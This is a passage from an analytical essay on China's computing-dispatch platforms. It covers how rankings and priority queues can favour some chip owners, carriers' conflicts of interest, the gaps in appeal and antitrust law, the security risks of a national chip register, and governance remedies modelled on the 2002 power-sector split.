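Rankings are the easiest way to favour an owner. Suppose the three owners in the example have 50, 30 and 20 chips, all equally good and equally priced, and customers need 50 chips in total. If the platform recommends the largest owner first, that owner rents out all 50 of its chips and the other two earn nothing. If the platform reverses the order, the two smaller owners rent out all their chips and the largest earns nothing, yet the ownership index is 3,800 in both cases.

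Priority rules affect customers in a similar way. Under the standard assumptions of the earlier queueing example, the average job at a centre that is busy 80% of the time waits for four times the average job length. Now suppose half the work gets priority and goes ahead of every ordinary job in the queue. Let ρ be the share of time the centre is busy and ρ₁ the share it spends on priority jobs. The average waits, in multiples of the average job length, are

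priority jobs: ρ ÷ (1 − ρ₁) = 0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.3

ordinary jobs: ρ ÷ [(1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ)] = 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 6.7

The average wait over all jobs is still four, so a platform that published only that figure would appear to treat everyone as before. Ordinary customers would wait five times as long as favoured ones, or ten times as long at a centre that is busy 90% of the time. Priority is therefore most valuable during a shortage, when a company that is denied it might miss a product launch even though nobody formally turned the company away.

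A platform can also exclude a provider by refusing to register it or to issue its identifiers. The harm depends on how many customers use the platform. Exclusion from Sichuan's platform, which has about ten customers, would be a minor nuisance, but exclusion from one that handled most of the country's rented computing could ruin a small provider.

No single body sets these rules in China today, because the NDA's dispatch operators, MIIT's interconnection nodes and the carriers all place jobs separately.

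The carriers' platforms may be the most important now. China Mobile's software manages and dispatches 147.7 EFLOPS, according to 虎嗅网. That is more than the NDA's platform could schedule at the end of 2025, and 35 EFLOPS more than China Mobile's own intelligent computing capacity. The extra capacity may belong to others, or the larger figure may include general-purpose computing. China Telecom's platform, Xirang, connects more than 77 EFLOPS, according to CAICT.

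A carrier that dispatches other owners' machines has a conflict of interest, because it also has its own machines to fill. China Mobile's conflict could grow. According to China Daily, its general manager, Chen Yangfan, said in September that the company would work on scheduling across different kinds of chips and invest in AI and chip companies. It could then recommend chips from a company it partly owned. Even if a recommendation were fair, a rejected chipmaker couldn't tell without seeing the ranking rules.

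The ministries don't appear to have published an appeal procedure for dispatch decisions, but general law offers some help. A company can ask for administrative review of an agency's decision. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids dominant companies from refusing customers or treating them unequally without good reason, and forbids agencies from using their powers to restrict competition. But the law presumes that a company is dominant when it has half the market, and a carrier with a tenth of cloud revenue is far below that. A complainant would have to persuade the authorities that routing is a separate market, and even a successful complaint would come too late for the job it wanted to run.

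### A list worth stealing

A full inventory would list the location, type and number of chips at each site and the customers who rent them. A hostile state could use it to choose targets for sabotage, or to find companies that obtained restricted Nvidia chips and then cut off their suppliers. Customer records would also show which military contractors and AI developers shared a building.

A cloud company could use the contract records to find out when a competitor's biggest deal ends and make the customer an offer the week before. So a carrier that runs a city platform shouldn't see the contracts that other providers report to the platform.

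The inventory also gives the Chinese government more power, even if the government never dispatches a job. A ministry that knows which companies are short of chips and which depend on foreign ones knows how much each would lose without a permit or a subsidy, so it can apply pressure more precisely. The same knowledge has ordinary uses, such as directing scarce Chinese-made chips to the companies that need them most.

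One alleged breach involved a national computing centre rather than a national register. Yee's CNN article *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* reported that a hacker was trying to sell more than 10 petabytes of data, allegedly including classified defence documents and missile designs. Experts believed the data came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, but the alleged breach may not have affected all of them. Tom's Hardware's *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center* called the incident unverified and said it might point to a systemic weakness.

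The alleged size of the theft is a reason for some caution about the claim. Sending 10 petabytes over a 10 Gbps link takes 93 days at full rate, so if the claim is true, either the thief had a much faster connection or the centre failed to stop an enormous flow of data for months.

A register of chips would be far easier to steal. At 200 bytes per chip, a list of ten million chips would take up two gigabytes. It would fit on a phone and cross the same link in under two seconds, so a security team watching for unusual traffic might never notice. The Tianjin case is therefore better evidence of the danger of putting many clients' work in one place than of the danger of keeping a register, though the register may be harder to protect.

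The state can reduce the damage from a breach by keeping the records apart. Cities could hold customer names and contracts, provinces could hold lists of chips, and the national platform could receive only totals for each site. A thief would then have to break into many systems to get all the records. But officials would also find it harder to combine them, for instance when they wanted to find one developer renting through subsidiaries in three cities. As a compromise, cities could send customer records upward only for very large users.

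### A check on the big clouds or a lever for the state

Supporters of pooling expect it to weaken the dominant cloud companies. With common codes and a shared marketplace, a small data centre can reach customers without a national sales force, and customers can compare it with Alibaba more easily. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Global Times that small users may also benefit.

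CAICT makes a related argument in its cloud report, that public cloud services have broken large companies' monopoly on advanced computing. But the leading public clouds it lists belong to Alibaba, China Telecom, China Mobile, Huawei and Tencent. A small company that rents from one of these five doesn't have to buy chips, but it depends on that provider. CAICT also reports that small and medium-sized cloud providers are under pressure and that the industry is consolidating faster.

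The supporters' main difficulty is that customers increasingly want more than chips. IDC finds that market share is moving quickly toward companies that have both computing power and large AI models. Alibaba designs its own chips, trains its own models and sells software that runs on both. A pool of unfamiliar chips in Gansu doesn't compete with that. Alibaba's cloud revenue growth accelerated as the public platforms expanded, so pooling has done little to weaken the company so far. Supporters can fairly reply that the platforms are new and that common interfaces will matter more once it becomes easier to move a model between chips.

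Critics worry more about the state and its carriers. The carriers own the long-distance networks that connect data centres, so a small provider may have to rent its link from a carrier while also selling through that carrier's shop and competing with its machines. The three carriers spent about 40 billion yuan on computing networks in the first half of 2026, over 80% more than a year earlier, according to 虎嗅网. If a national platform adopted their software, they could gain influence over machines they had not paid for.

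The best answer to the critics is that dispatch is mostly voluntary and adds little to the power the Chinese state already has through licences, permits and its control of the carriers. Several platforms also compete for jobs, so a provider that one platform treats badly can try another.

That answer is convincing for today's platforms, but less so for a future unified one. Withdrawing a licence is drastic and visible, and it needs a legal reason. Moving a company from third to thirtieth in a list of recommendations is neither drastic nor visible, so officials could do it to a company they would never dare to close. The critics' concern is therefore better founded than the supporters' hope, though it depends on a platform having a much larger share of the market than any has today.

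China dealt with a similar conflict in 2002, when it split its state power company. It put the grid and most of the power stations into separate companies so that the body dispatching electricity would have less reason to favour its own plants. A computing equivalent would be a dispatcher that owns no chips and has no stake in a chipmaker. It could publish its ranking and priority rules, record every decision, and let a separate body hear complaints promptly. The state would still own the computing grid, as it does the electricity grid, so this would protect providers from the carriers much better than from the government.
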